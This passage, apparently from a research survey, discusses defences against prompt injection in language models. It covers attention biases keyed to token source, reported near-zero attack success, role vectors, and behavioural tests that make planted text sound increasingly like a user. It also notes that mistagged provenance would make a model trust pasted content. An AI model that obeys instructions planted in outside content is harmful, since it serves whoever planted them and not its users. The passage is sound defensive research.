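Here r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub> are the sources of the two tokens, and b is a learned number for each pair of sources. A b of −3 would multiply a token's attention weight by e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The design makes b strongly negative when the assistant's tokens attend to outside content and leaves it near zero when they attend to the user's words.

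Zhang and colleagues report attack success near zero on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, with about the same general usefulness as the original model. They also report that the design resisted attacks optimised with full access to it. If these results hold up, they are the best evidence so far that a strong enough tag can work on unfamiliar text. But part of the protection comes from the added term reducing the influence of outside text, whether or not the model recognises its source. The term can't remove that influence completely, because the model still has to read a web page to summarise it. *DRIP* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead edits the representations of individual tokens.

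### Testing these designs with role probes

Role probes alone would not show whether these models have stopped relying on style. Kariyappa and Suh add a role vector directly to the activations, so a probe at the same layer could detect the role from that vector even if the model never used it. Researchers would also need a behavioural test, such as Zverev and colleagues' separation score, and would need to repeat it while making the planted text sound more and more like a user. A model that relied only on the tag would behave the same however much the text sounded like a user.

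All these designs also need software that correctly tracks where each piece of text came from. If it tags a pasted article as the user's own words, a stronger tag would only make the model more likely to treat the article that way.
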